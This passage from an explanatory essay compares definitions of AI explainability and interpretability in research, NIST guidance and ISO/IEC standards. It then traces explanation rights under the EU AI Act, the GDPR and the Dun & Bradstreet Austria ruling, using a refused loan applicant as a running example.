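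Getting the right gist can take expertise. Broniatowski imagines several programs that detect malicious accounts. One is right 52.4 percent of the time and another only 26.7 percent. A novice would probably prefer the first. An expert who knows that half the accounts are malicious would see that the first is hardly better than tossing a coin, while the second would be right 73.3 percent of the time with its labels swapped. Broniatowski therefore recommends different outputs for different types of user.

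Another of Broniatowski's examples is a rejected rental applicant. The explanation puts the applicant's details into the model's equation and shows that the result is below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and needs to establish one. The interpretation identifies a cause, so it probably does more than the equation to help the applicant understand the cause of the decision, as Miller's definition requires.

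But an interpretation in this sense doesn't have to identify a cause. The driver who goes to a mechanic doesn't know why the light came on and couldn't have predicted it. So a person can interpret an output without meeting either Miller's definition or the prediction definition. Decades of experiments support fuzzy-trace theory, but Broniatowski cites only preliminary data for this distinction between interpretation and explanation.

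NIST adopted similar definitions in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of its output given the system's intended purpose. It associates explainability with how a system made a decision and interpretability with why. It also suggests organisations can make a system more interpretable by describing why it made a particular prediction. This is closer to Miller's definition than the driver's interpretation was. If the lender told our applicant "your payment record makes you too risky at your income", that would explain why it made the decision without allowing the applicant to predict anyone else's result.

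NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House asked NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Removing them would not affect these definitions.

### Reasons the system may not have used

In 2022 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a joint AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. It defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A note adds that explainability should answer "why?" without arguing that the result was the best one. NIST had assigned that question to interpretability.

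A later technical specification, from ISO/IEC (2025), has a new definition. A system is explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for its behaviour, which includes single decisions as well as patterns across many. "Decision" is almost as broad as in Miller's survey and can mean a class, a sentence or an image. The specification acknowledges that some people distinguish interpretability from explainability but chooses not to. It does distinguish interpretation from explanation:

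| Term | Meaning in the specification | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | any circumstance that can lead to a decision | the two missed payments, or the rule that takes off 3 points for each |
| Rationale | information on which the system based the decision | the income and missed payments that gave a score of 1 |
| Justification | information sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not the system used it | the same information, if it is enough for a refusal |
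| Explanation | a rationale or justification, expressed so that people can understand it | the lender's letter |
| Interpretation | a person's understanding of a rationale or justification | what the applicant learns from the letter |

"Reasons" can be either rationales or justifications, and the two can differ. Suppose the lender adds a first step that refuses anyone who earns less than 20,000 without checking their payments. No decisions change, because the formula already refused all these people. The applicant who earns 15,000 and has missed two payments would score 3 − 6 = −3, which is enough for a refusal, so this calculation is a justification. But it isn't the rationale, because the system never used the payments. A person who understood only the justification would know a reason in the specification's sense and could still be wrong about what the system did.

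The specification also defines terms related to prediction, but its definition of explainability doesn't depend on them. "Behavioural accuracy" is how well the outcomes an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. The neighbour's postcode rule would score highly on the lender's past cases. "Simulatability" is the ability to apply a system's criteria "mentally" to obtain the output, which seems to rule out pen and paper. According to a note, access to millions of parameters doesn't usually make a model intelligible, so the owner of Kimi K3's weights does no better than the neighbour.

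For end users such as loan applicants, ISO/IEC recommend emphasising what the person can understand and control. They add that an explanation can put comprehension and control ahead of "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". Choosing the most useful of several true causes seems harmless, and Miller would expect it. But a lender could break the law by simplifying until the stated reasons are no longer the real ones.

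### The system's output and the lender's decision

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the organisation that uses a system from the person affected by it. Article 13 requires providers, who develop high-risk systems, to make those systems transparent enough for deployers, who use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". If the lender bought its model from a software company, the company would have to supply instructions on matters such as the model's accuracy and limitations.

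The Act doesn't define "interpret". A loan officer who could predict every score, or trace each one to its causes, might still use the scores badly if they didn't know how often people with that score repay their loans. An officer who doesn't know the formula, but knows how reliable the scores are and when to disregard them, seems closer to what Article 13 requires and to NIST's idea of interpretation. Causes still matter, because the instructions must also cover, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

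Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask the deployer of an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision about them and the "main elements" of that decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment. It applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

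Miller treats the model's output as the decision, whereas in Article 86 the decision is what the lender does after receiving the output. Suppose the model's output is "approve", but a loan officer refuses the loan because the applicant's employer is about to close. Someone who had predicted the output, or knew exactly what caused it, would still not know why the lender refused. If the officer follows the model, the cause of the output explains most of the decision, but the applicant is also entitled to know that the officer relied on the output.

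### Which provisions apply in December 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, days before one of the main stages began. It postponed most requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
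| Article 13, for products under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

Credit assessment is among the postponed uses, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Article 86 is in a different part of the EU AI Act, so the general date in the Act's *Article 113* still applies to it. Applicants refused credit therefore seem to have had a right to an explanation since August.

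The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not yet have much practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means that a private lender that never changes its model might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

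Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The most important such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a credit score counts as such a decision when a company other than the one that produced it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

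If a loan officer treats the score as only one of several considerations, the applicant may for now have no right to an explanation under the GDPR or Article 86, though consumer credit law may still provide one.

### The logic involved

The main ruling on what this information must include is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. But according to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, so anyone who used it to predict the phone company's decision would have been wrong.

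An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought it should also list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the disclosure. With this information, CK could probably have calculated her own score and predicted other people's.

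The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach, holding that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from giving an explanation. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarised the test as whether people can understand which of their data the system used and how.

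The Court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but left the Austrian court to decide. Our lender could write: "We used your income and your missed payments. We would have approved the loan if you had missed one payment instead of two, or if you had earned 50,000." An applicant who understood this would know two causes of the refusal and would largely meet Miller's definition for this decision. They might still not be able to predict whether a colleague would get a loan. The letter less clearly describes a "procedure", since it includes no score or threshold.

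The word "actually" excludes the neighbour's theory. The lender could not offer the postcode rule as an explanation, even if it matched every past decision, because the lender never applied it. The word would also exclude a surrogate that used the wrong inputs, however well it predicted the outputs. US law is similar. Under the rules that Broniatowski quotes, lenders must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal and accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender would have to name the missed payments or the income, but this wording doesn't require it to tell the applicant how much either would have to change.

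The Court required an explanation because people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The GDPR separately entitles people to see their data, so our applicant could find a missed payment that the lender had recorded by mistake. The explanation would then show that the mistake changed the decision.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one. The Court ruled that a country can't impose a general ban like this. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge could therefore read the lender's formula and check that the letter was true, while the applicant received only the letter and could not check it from that alone.
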